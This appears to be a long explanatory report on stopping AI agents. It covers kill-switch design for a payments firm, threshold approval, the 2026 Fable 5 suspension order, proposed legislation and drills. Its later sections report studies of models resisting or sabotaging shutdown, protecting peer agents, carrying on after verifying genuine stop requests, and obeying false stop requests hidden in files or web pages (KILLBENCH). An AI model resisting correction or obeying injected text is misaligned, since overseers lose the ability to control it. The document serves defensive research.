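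A **vehicle** should stop accepting new trips before its permission runs out. If the permission does run out, the car should leave the traffic lanes, park, turn on its hazard lights and let the passengers out, which requires its cameras, steering and computer. An off-switch like Petrie's on the car's main chip would disable that computer, so the designer would need to give the task of parking to separate hardware.

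The fallback also shouldn't depend on remote staff. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and Waymo's robotaxis got stuck at junctions. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reported Waymo's explanation that the cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and had crossed more than 7,000 of them, but sometimes asked staff for confirmation. So many asked at once that the answers came late, which added to the congestion. Enough staff for a normal day may be far too few when one event affects every car.

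A **drone** uses power even to hover, and it falls if its motors shut down. If it loses its command link, it can hover briefly in case the link returns, then fly home or land at a place chosen before take-off. The battery limits how long it can wait. If the drone has 12 minutes of power left and is eight minutes from home, it has to turn back within four minutes, or sooner in a headwind. Jamming may also block satellite navigation, so the drone needs another way to find its route or a safe way to land nearby.

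A **payments agent** can usually wait without putting anyone in danger. As in an orderly pause, it should start no new payments and record the results of those in progress, while the gateway blocks any new ones it attempts. The conventional payment program or a member of staff may need to make a few payments, such as wages due that day.

*HearthNet* (2026), a system of agents for controlling smart homes, has a useful procedure for handling the work an unresponsive agent leaves behind. After an agent misses two heartbeats in a row, it uses a shared log to sort the agent's tasks into confirmed, in progress and blocked. It can then reassign a task in progress to another agent that has the right abilities and a new permission. The example firm should copy the sorting but not the automatic reassignment, because it has to settle unanswered payments with the bank first.

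When a HearthNet agent restarts, it must load the current state from the shared record and request new authorisation. The system rejects commands based on an old state or an expired permission. The payment agents should also load the current state and request new authorisation when the link returns, or they may pay invoices that staff already paid by hand during the outage.

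## Who may send a command, and how misuse is prevented

A duty officer at the example firm could pause all 200 agents out of spite, and the command would pass every check in the receiver because the signature would be genuine, the counter new and the time limit unexpired. Cryptography establishes which key signed a command, but not whether the person with that key had a good reason or any right to use it.

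### The power to stop and the right to stop

| Party | What it can usually stop | What gives it the right | Where power and right differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Its own agents, credentials and connections | It runs the system | Its contracts may oblige it to keep the service going |
| Developer | A model service on its own servers | Its terms of service | Its licence may forbid a use that it has no means of stopping on other people's machines |
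| Cloud host | Rented servers, storage and connections | Its contract, or an order from a court or agency | It can shut a whole account, but often can't tell which program is the faulty agent |
| Chip maker | Nothing after the sale, unless it built in an off-switch | A licence, if the buyer accepted one | A built-in switch would also work on customers who have done nothing wrong |
| Government | Very little directly | A law | It has to order somebody else to carry out the stop |

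An outside service can often block an AI agent that uses it, but may not know whether it has the legal right to do so. LinkedIn blocked a company called hiQ from copying its users' profiles, and hiQ won a preliminary injunction against the block. LinkedIn eventually prevailed through its contract terms and a settlement, but this took more than five years. Perez expects disputes over blocking AI agents to start from cases like this one. The example firm can avoid such a dispute with its bank by giving the bank written permission to block the agents.

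### Which of the two is usually missing

Perez tried to measure whether the power or the right to stop an AI system is more often missing, using the 1,480 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI. Perez used 80 incidents to develop a set of questions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately answer them for the other 1,400. The questions covered what had stopped each system, if anything did, and what could have stopped it. Perez settled the models' disagreements by rules fixed in advance, and personally decided the contested cases that involved agents or physical harm.

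After excluding 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained. Nothing interrupted the system in 972 of these (80%). Of the other 241, companies decided to stop the system themselves in 76, agencies ordered the stop in 58, courts ordered it in 41, and platform or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. Automatic technical stops were the least common, at 32.

In 340 of the 972 cases, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but none was available. Perez judged that 506 of these lacked the legal or institutional authority for a stop and 126 lacked the technology. One example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, but no institution existed to suspend or withdraw it.

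Perez's claim that the missing element is usually legal therefore fits the database as a whole, but not the cases involving agents, where the gap was legal in only five of 35 (14%). Even the overall figure depends on Perez's choice to count deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, although there is also no reliable way to screen such content in advance. Informational harms make up 236 of the 506 legal gaps. If all 236 were counted as technical instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 43%.

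The coding is also uncertain. Before Perez settled their disagreements, the two models' answers matched in about 80% of incidents on what stopped the system, and in about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. There is no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps. Perez's categories also point to different gaps for payment agents, because the gap was legal in 92% of the economic harms but rarely among agents. Only six of the 30 technical gaps among agents involved software; most of the others involved vehicles or robots. Six cases are too few for a payments firm to infer much from, so it should make sure it has both the technical means and the legal authority to stop its agents.

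### Misuse by people with valid access

Suppose the firm gives signing keys to five employees. One of them, about to be dismissed, could pause the agents an hour before a payment deadline and make 36,000 payments late. A saboteur might instead ignore a real alarm, because that would look like an honest mistake. Limits on sending commands don't prevent this, so several people need to see each alarm and be able to act on it.

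The threat of a kill command may be enough for extortion. A keyholder who can single-handedly destroy a $5 million model can demand money for not doing it, and a criminal can threaten the keyholder for the same purpose. Both threats are much less effective if the command needs more than one person's approval.

Pressure can come from a manager who doesn't want a pause on the last day of the quarter, an important customer, or an official who asks for a stop without naming a law that requires one. The firm should accept such requests only in writing, have a lawyer check the legal basis, and keep them in the same log as the commands.

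Mistakes are probably more common than any of these. An officer may select the live system instead of the test system, or enter yesterday's group of agents. Before the officer signs, the screen should show what the command would affect, such as "200 agents, 600 payments a minute". A second approver should work out the target from the original alarm, because someone who looks only at the first officer's screen will repeat any error on it.

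When a program sends the command, whoever sets its trigger has the authority. Alex Goryachev (2026) makes this point about OpenAI's plan for autonomous shutdowns, under which a private company would decide when its own system stops. At the example firm, an employee who can change the trigger from "ten duplicates in ten minutes" to "ten thousand" could effectively disable the automatic pause without using a key. Changing a trigger should therefore require at least two people, even if one person may send the command.

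### Threshold approval

Under threshold approval, a command is valid only if at least *m* of *n* keyholders approve it. Each of them signs the same command, with the same target, counter and time limit, and the receiver counts the valid signatures from different keys. If each person is available with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that at least *m* are available is:

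*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = *m* to *k* = *n*

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. Suppose each of the five keyholders is reachable 90% of the time. For a three-of-five rule, the sum is:

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.0729 + 0.3281 + 0.5905 ≈ 99.1%

The same formula gives the chance of abuse. If each keyholder has a 1% chance of being corrupt, *p* is 0.01, and the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 1 in 100,000.

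| Approvals needed | Chance that enough keyholders are reachable | Chance that enough are corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 4.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 1 in 20 million |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 1 in 10 billion |

The table assumes that each keyholder becomes unreachable or corrupt independently of the others, but real keyholders share offices, phone networks and managers. If there is a 1% chance that one event, such as a phone outage, puts all five out of reach, the three-of-five rule works 98.2% of the time. The risk of abuse is more sensitive to these shared links. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one fraudster or chief executive can talk all five into approving a command, abuse becomes about a hundred times as likely as the table shows. The firm should choose keyholders from different departments and places, with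 different managers, and require each to confirm the reason for the command separately.

The number of approvals to require depends on the command. This example uses the earlier costs of $50,000 for a needless pause and $2 million for ignoring a real fault, and assumes that the 1% is a yearly figure and that the firm has one real emergency a year. With one approval, the expected cost of abuse and unreachable keyholders is $2,470 a year. With three approvals, it is about $17,100, nearly all of it from emergencies in which the firm can't reach enough people.

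Requiring two approvals would cost only about $970, not counting the time it takes to find a second person. If the $2 million of harm builds up evenly over a day, each minute of delay costs about $1,400. A second approval that takes much more than a minute therefore costs more than it saves, so one person should be able to order a pause.

Destroying a model calls for a stricter rule than stopping it. If any one of five keyholders could order destruction, abuse would cost the firm an expected $245,000 a year, based on its $5 million model. Requiring three of the five cuts that to about $49. Staff can usually stop the model and then look for the other keyholders. If a thief is copying the weights and there is no time to reach three people, one person can cut the network, which halts the copying and is easy to reverse.

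Resume commands and memory snapshots fall in between. Misusing either can do more harm than a needless pause, and neither is as urgent as a pause, so two approvals seem reasonable for each.

Threshold approval protects only the official command, so a storage administrator who can delete the weights directly can bypass it. Anyone who can edit the list of keyholders can add three accomplices, so changing the list must require at least as many approvals as the most dangerous command. The keyholders also need to read what they are signing on separate devices. Otherwise, a single compromised console could show all three a pause command while they sign a destruction command.

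### Logging, review and restoration

A firm that lets one person pause its payments has to find out quickly if the pause was a mistake. For every command, including those the receiver rejected, the log should record who asked for it, who approved or refused it, the reason, the target and the receiver's reply. The keyholders must not be able to edit the log. Keeping a copy on a system run by another department is enough for most purposes.

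Someone who took no part in the decision should review every pause, within an hour if the agents are still stopped. The reviewer should also look for alarms that nobody acted on, since these don't appear in the command log. Staff shouldn't be punished for a pause made in good faith that proves mistaken, or they will hesitate next time.

Each stop command also needs a plan for lifting it, which names in advance who can do so, what evidence they need and how soon they must answer. The agents should stay paused until someone with that authority lifts the pause. The person who ordered it must not be the only one able to lift it, or a saboteur could order a pause and prolong it by switching off their phone. If any two of the other four keyholders can approve a resume command, at least two will be reachable 99.6% of the time.

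### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the U.S. Commerce Department. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those it employed. It disabled both models for everyone within hours.

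The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic ran those tests itself, and it complained that the letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders had little evidence for judging the dispute.

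**Legal basis.** *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce inform a company that certain exports need a licence because they might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The letter formally required a licence, but since Anthropic had none, it was in practice an immediate ban.

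It is doubtful that the law extends this far. A user abroad who sends a prompt to Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if they already applied. Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the same regulations exempt compiled software even though people can sometimes reconstruct its source code. Rozenshtein, however, considers the legal framework at least plausible. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to have the order set aside.

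Anthropic could not limit the stop to foreign nationals. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States. Anthropic would have needed a list of users whose nationality it had already verified. Two weeks later, Commerce made a narrower arrangement possible by exempting certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. A provider that wants to be able to obey a partial order has to collect information such as users' nationality beforehand, which reduces their privacy.

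Mythos 5 returned for a group of US organisations after 14 days. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

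**Consequences.** CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, argued that the order hurt the people defending computer systems and angered Europeans. An article in Lawfare described a loss of trust among users worldwide and noted that the Japanese company Sakana now advertises a model "without the risk of export controls". Both are commentators' judgements, and neither measures how many customers left. If the firm in the example had rented Fable 5 instead of holding its own weights, and had no substitute, it would have had about 15.6 million payments waiting after 18 days. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a firm that had already tested one could have switched that evening.

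Some people suspected that the order was politically motivated. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies, and that the defence secretary, whose department was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, celebrated the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, denied that the decision rested on a call from Amazon's chief executive. "It was based on our evaluation of the risks," he said, according to S&P Global. The available evidence doesn't settle whether the motives were political. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* asks who should be able to use such a switch and on what evidence, neither of which was specified in any US statute.

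### The AI Kill Switch Act

The bill before the U.S. Congress, H.R. 9917, would provide part of one. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026.

A company falls under the bill if it operates a covered AI system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar connection, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. To be covered, a system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The example firm would be exempt, because it doesn't offer its model to anyone else. A developer that only publishes its weights for download might be exempt too. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

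**What triggers an order.** The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Loss of control, where the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

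None of these counts if it happens during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began in a test and spread outside it, so lawyers could argue either way about whether it counts. The sponsor's copy of the bill is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

The Secretary orders the stop through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be proportionate and may require any of the graded steps described earlier. The company must confirm that it has complied, and the government must then verify this.

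**Appeal and penalties.** The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't reply within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The fine would be up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, and up to $2 million for other violations. A company that earns $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, could hardly afford to disobey, but one that earns $100 million a day could treat the fine as a business expense for a while.

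Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, argues that the June order shows the bill is necessary, because Washington had to improvise with a trade law and had no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, likewise complains of blunt tools and a lack of proportionate remedies. But the bill would probably not have authorised the June stop. It allows an emergency order only after an incident has occurred, and in June researchers had only found a way past a model's safeguards. Unless Congress broadened that condition, a government facing the same report would still have to look for another law.

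Lieu also cites polling in which 86% of voters wanted companies to maintain a shutdown capability, and compares the bill with the government's powers to recall food, toys and cars. Support for the capability doesn't settle who should control it. A Washington Examiner opinion piece makes the opposite case in its title, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*. The fear has some basis, because a switch on a model that hospitals or power companies depend on would be a valuable target for attackers. Under the bill, the Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but companies don't have to protect the switch against forged commands or corrupt employees. The bill also sets no conditions for lifting an order.

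In August, Lieu urged Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year. Perez wrote in early October that Congress had still not enacted any federal system for stopping AI.

### Other laws and orders

The EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state, but the Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The Act doesn't define a safe state or address systems that resist being stopped. The high-risk list covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so it probably leaves out agents that pay a company's invoices.

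Perez examined 40 legal and policy instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding stop requirements in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may run again. In Britain, the industry group NEPIC calls governments' grounds for ordering a shutdown "muddled and fragmented", and reports that a member of parliament has proposed an amendment on AI that escapes human control.

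American regulators can already order companies to destroy AI models in some cases. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission told Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete any models it had trained on its users' biometric data. The company had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, because outsiders can't easily check whether any copies remain.

States can also sue after the harm. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*, alleging that the company had endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. A lawsuit may change how a company behaves, but it is too slow to stop an agent that is already running.

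Perez proposes both a legal duty to maintain a working stop at every point where someone can halt an agent and emergency authority over infrastructure such as cloud hosts. Supervisors would also get access to the evidence they need to justify a stop. These duties would suit agents better than a single button because they cover the sub-agents and outside services that keep running after a stop at one point.

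### Revocation by contract

A company can use a contract to settle who may stop its agents, without waiting for legislation. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* reports that some customers already ask AI suppliers for kill-switch terms in their contracts.

*Law at the Speed of AI* takes this much further. It proposes an independent register that ties every agent to a person or company responsible for it. Contracts and other legal instruments, written partly as code, would set out what the agent may do, and software would check each action against them as it happens. The responsible party would revoke the agent's authority by ending the legal permission itself. Other companies' systems would then refuse to deal with the agent, even if its process were still running.

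This would help most where the operator has no technical control, as with the bank's queue. It has no effect on counterparties that never joined the scheme, which the paper lists as a limit. A stolen agent working for criminals would look for those counterparties. Nobody has yet tested the design in practice.

The example firm can get much of the benefit from an ordinary contract with its bank. The contract could name the five keyholders, require the bank to block the agents within five seconds of a signed notice from any one of them, and require two signatures to lift the block. It should also specify who bears the loss if the bank is slow, since the bank has a much stronger reason to act in time if it is liable for every payment it lets through after the deadline.

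## Testing whether the command works

A contract that requires the bank to block the agents within five seconds gives little assurance if nobody has ever sent the notice that triggers the block. The bank may have changed the address for notices, a keyholder's signature may have expired, or the list of agents may be out of date. If the firm doesn't run a drill, it will discover such problems only in an emergency.

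### A drill for the payments firm

To run a full drill, the firm needs a test system with 200 agents on ten hosts and a mock bank that keeps records but moves no money. The firm should set the pass marks before the drill, because people who set them afterwards tend to choose marks they have already met.

| What the firm measures | How | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the last payment | From the officer's decision to the last payment the mock bank accepts | 30 seconds, or at most 300 payments |
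| Time to quiescence | From the same decision until staff know the outcome of every request | 5 minutes |
| Activity left over | Organisers hide five leftovers in the system | Staff find all five, and none makes a payment |
| Forged and replayed commands | Organisers send 1,000 bad commands with ten genuine ones among them | The receiver rejects every bad command and obeys every genuine one |
| Lost link | Organisers unplug the control server | Payments end within 10 minutes of the last signed permission |
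| Recovery | Organisers compare the mock bank's records with the list of invoices | The agents pay every invoice exactly once and reach full speed within 2 hours |
| Accidental stops | Staff count them on the live system for a year | At most one |

A drill should measure the time from the decision to send the command, because a timer that starts when the command leaves the console misses the minutes spent logging in and finding the key. The drill should include genuine commands as well as forged ones, because a receiver that has crashed also rejects every forgery. Some of the bad commands should be recordings of genuine commands from an earlier drill. The organisers should send a few of these just after the receiver restarts, when it may have lost the counter it uses to detect repeated commands.

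The hidden leftovers could include a sub-agent missing from the process manager's list, a program running behind a wrapper, a message waiting in a queue, a job scheduled for midnight and a saved instruction that a restarted agent would read. Lu warns that saved instructions, shared memory and altered configurations can affect other programs after a run ends. The command must also stop any agents that help run the test, such as one that writes the invented invoices.

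Suppose the organisers switch off the gateway's automatic pause and make one payment in a hundred a duplicate. The duty officer, who knows only that a drill will happen this month, decides at 10:14 to stop the agents. The last payment goes through 26 seconds later, after 260 payments, and by 10:18 staff have accounted for every request they know of. The organisers then move the test system's clock forward to midnight. The scheduled job runs and tries to pay an invoice, but the mock bank's block rejects the payment. The firm still fails the drill because staff had found only four of the five leftovers. The job they missed would have paid the invoice on a route without a block.

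The firm should judge the command's speed by the slowest drill. If 59 drills take ten seconds each and one takes half an hour, the average is about 40 seconds, which looks like only a small delay.

A test system never quite matches the live one, so the firm should also stop one live host for five minutes each month, at a quiet hour. This delays 300 payments.

### What a run of clean drills proves

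Suppose the stop works in 60 drills out of 60. If each drill has an independent chance *p* of failing, the chance of 60 successes is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, the firm sets that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

A stop that fails one time in twenty could therefore still have produced this record. For larger numbers of drills, dividing 3 by the number of drills gives nearly the same answer.

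| Drills without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible | Time needed at one drill a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10 weeks |
| 60 | 4.9% | 14 months |
| 300 | 1.0% | Nearly 6 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 58 years |

A single failure in 60 tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 7.7%. Similarly, even if a year passes without an accidental stop, the true rate could be three a year, which would cost the firm $150,000 annually.

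Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the drills are independent and resemble a real emergency. Sixty drills in one week, with the same officer and the same software, mostly repeat one test. A software update may also introduce a fault that none of the earlier drills could have found. Full drills are therefore much better at finding faults than at proving that faults are rare. The firm can run thousands of automated tests on the receiver overnight, but it has to vary the messages and conditions, because sending the same forged message to the same program 3,000 times only produces the same answer.

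Experiments on AI models have the same problem. In BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, OpenAI's o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs (95% confidence interval 8% to 22%). Palisade Research's original experiment found resistance in 23.4% of 1,000 runs (20.9% to 26.1%). BlueDot Impact considers the difference unsurprising for such a small sample. But if the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so the two set-ups may have differed as well.

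### Testing destruction on copies

The firm can't test a destruction command on its own model, because a successful test would cost it $5 million. It can make a dummy, a worthless file of the same size as the weights. The dummy is encrypted with a separate key and stored on the same drives and backup system as the weights. Two keyholders arm the command and a third completes it, as in the real procedure. Someone who wasn't involved then tries to recover the file by searching the backups, reading the drives and trying every spare key.

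The dummy model's key and target identifier must differ from the real model's, and the receiver should refuse a command that combines one model's key with the other's identifier. Otherwise a mistake during the rehearsal could destroy the real model.

A successful rehearsal shows only that the method works on copies the firm knows about. To find any others, the firm has to search its storage for pieces of the real weights, which it can do without destroying anything.

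Testing the command on chips is expensive because each test permanently disables a chip. Disabling 60 of the firm's $30,000 accelerators would cost $1.8 million, and 60 successes would still be compatible with a failure rate as high as about 5%. The manufacturer should do the testing because it can spread the cost over a whole production run.

### Why a system might resist a stop

The agents in the drill do nothing to hinder it, but an agent in a real emergency might. The usual argument for expecting this comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026): "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A sufficiently intelligent machine with the goal of fetching coffee would understand that it will fail if somebody switches it off first. It would therefore have a reason to disable the switch, even if it had no fear of death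 or wish to survive. The same holds for almost any other definite goal.

Suppose a system's objective assigns a value *V* to finishing the task, somebody will stop the system with probability *q*, and disabling the stop lowers the objective by *c*. A system that maximises its objective disables the stop whenever *qV* > *c*. The designer can raise *c* by penalising interference, but has to guess how large *V* and *q* will be.

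However, this conclusion doesn't follow for a system that has no preference about how long it runs, and it reverses for one whose goal is to be shut down. Conitzer explores a system whose primary goal is to shut itself down, with useful work as a secondary goal if it can't. It would run inside two sandboxes, one within the other. The outer one is as strong as possible, but the inner one is deliberately weak, so that any dangerous ability would also let the system out to reach a shutdown button. The button could be a web page that ends the system when the system visits it. A system that gained unrestricted internet access could then stop at once, while a weaker system would never reach the page and would do the work instead.

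Conitzer raises serious objections to this plan. The system might do damage on its way to shutting down, or start other systems to make sure it stays off. It might delay while it arranges better conditions for its shutdown. Operators who lose a useful system might restart it with a stronger inner sandbox, and repeat this until the safeguard no longer works. Training might also produce a system that only appears to have the intended goal. The proposal is theoretical, but it shows that resistance to shutdown follows from particular goals and not from intelligence alone.

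Current language models don't fit either argument neatly. As Conitzer notes, a prompt that states a goal is only one influence on a model's output, so it takes experiments to find out whether a given model resists shutdown.

### Experiments on interference

The figure of up to 97% mentioned at the beginning comes from Schlatter et al. (2026), *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. The models they tested had an unfinished task when the shutdown came, which is the situation in Russell's argument. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* re-examined the experiment and did not rule out a drive for self-preservation, but found too many other possible explanations to infer one. A model told both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown may just be resolving the conflict between the two instructions badly.

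Knecht, Schaller, Summerfield and Hagendorff removed that conflict in *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, published in September 2026, when they tested whether one agent would interfere with the shutdown of another. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), they gave the agents no task to complete before the shutdown, only an instruction to explore their surroundings. Financial Express reports that across 17 models, agents interfered in 38.3% of the runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of the control runs.

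| Change to the experiment | Effect on the rate of interference |
|---|---|
| The shutdown is harder to reverse | Higher |
| More agents take part | Higher |
| The agents have explicit orders not to interfere | Lower, but not zero |
| The agent facing shutdown is unfamiliar | Lower |
| Shutdown appears as a routine event | Much lower |
| The agents have an unrelated task | Almost zero |
| The task itself triggers the shutdown | Higher again |

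The last two rows matter most to the payments firm. Its agents pay invoices, a task unrelated to the shutdown, so the 38.3% probably overstates how often they would interfere. But if the firm gave one agent the job of stopping the others, that agent's task would trigger the shutdown, and interference became more common again in that condition. This is a strong reason to use conventional software to stop the agents.

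An average over 17 models can also hide large differences between them. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* tested four older models and found that mentioning a second AI system raised self-preservation from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash. The models fell into three groups, one of which complied fully. A firm should therefore test the specific model it uses, and test again when it switches to another.

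All of this happened in simulations. Financial Express points out that the Knecht study doesn't show that current systems would resist a real shutdown, or could defeat a properly designed mechanism. The rates measure how often agents tried to interfere when the set-up allowed it. If the firm's agents can't write to the process manager or the gateway, the same tendency has much less effect.

The results do suggest testing agents together. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reported similar behaviour months earlier in research from Berkeley and Santa Cruz. Theoretical work also supports testing them together. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026), by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, shows that agents which each accept correction when alone can resist it as a group once they take account of one another's choices. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety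 Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs pairs of agents that are safe on every input individually but unsafe when they exchange messages. Neither result shows how likely this is in practice, but both mean that 200 successful tests of single agents can't replace one test of all 200 together.

### Stopping an agent with text

Some operators will still rely on a written instruction to stop. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works by inserting a stop request at various points in recordings of agents at work and observing how seven models responded. The 63,000 tests drew on two sets of programming tasks and a collection of real developers' sessions. The models could use a separate program to check the request's signature before deciding what to do.

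The models usually complied with stop requests. They ignored, postponed or refused 0.8% of them in one set of programming tasks, 3.6% in the other and 1.4% in the developers' sessions. The table below gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, the harder of the two programming sets. Its last column covers tests in which the researchers hid a false stop request in a file or database result that the agent read during its work, and the agent had no way to check the signature.

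| Model | Didn't stop, signature check available | Didn't stop, no signature check | Obeyed a hidden false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

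Without a signature check, a model that readily obeys its operator's stop request also tends to obey a stranger's. If the example firm's 200 agents behaved like Gemini 3.1 Pro, a supplier who hid a stop request in every agent's invoices would halt about 160 of them. If they behaved like Qwen, the firm's own typed request would leave 95 agents running, making 285 payments a minute. These numbers only illustrate the problem, because behavior on programming tasks may be a poor guide to behavior on payments.

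The signature check helps most models a great deal, but it doesn't make the stop reliable, because a model, unlike a conventional receiver, can confirm a signature and still carry on working. In the developers' sessions, 60.8% of the failures to stop came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine. Some models gave unfinished work as the reason. Kimi, for instance, verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted a repair.

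Anyone testing a stop command has to watch what the agent does as well as what it says. In 77% of the failures in runs without a signature check, the agent carried on without refusing or asking for more time. The timing of the request also matters. With the check available, Qwen failed to stop in 21.6% of tests early in a Terminal-Bench recording and 2.9% near the end, while DeepSeek became less compliant towards the end of recordings in the other programming set. Wording matters too. In the Terminal-Bench runs without a check, a warning about the computing budget failed ten times as often as an order from a manager. A drill that always interrupts the agent at the same point, or always uses the same wording, would miss such differences.

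**KILLBENCH**, the benchmark introduced in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tests a harder case, in which the agent is already doing something harmful and the defender controls only a web page the agent reads. Its eight kinds of harmful task include collecting personal data, harassment and searching websites for security flaws. The researchers wrote 550 harmful requests and placed one of four stop texts on the second page each agent visited. They tested Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and a version of Qwen with its safety training removed. They also gave 250 legitimate tasks to GPT-5.2, which completed 78.7% of them with no stop text present.

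| Stop text | Harmful runs that halted on reading it | Legitimate tasks completed despite it |
|---|---|---|
| A text found by automated search, which leads the model to judge its task illegitimate | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| A handwritten order to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| A legal warning that cites real statutes | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| A string of characters optimised against a different model | 3.7% | 48.4% |

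The first column of results is an average over 13 combinations of model and agent design, excluding runs in which the agent refused before it reached the text. The highest single result was 98.1%, for the automatically found text against an agent using Grok-4.3 that could also see images. GPT-5.2 halted in 46.2% of runs on average and Gemma 4 in 8.9%. When an agent's system prompt told it to ignore stop messages on web pages, as an attacker's surely would, the handwritten order worked in 7.7% of runs and the automatically found text in 16.4%. The legal warning halted the model without safety training in fewer than 1% of runs.

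KILLBENCH also gives the defender easier conditions than the open web would. The researchers ensured that every agent that reached the second page read the text, while a real agent might skip the page or cut the text out. They ran each combination only once and counted halts without checking how much harm the agent had done.

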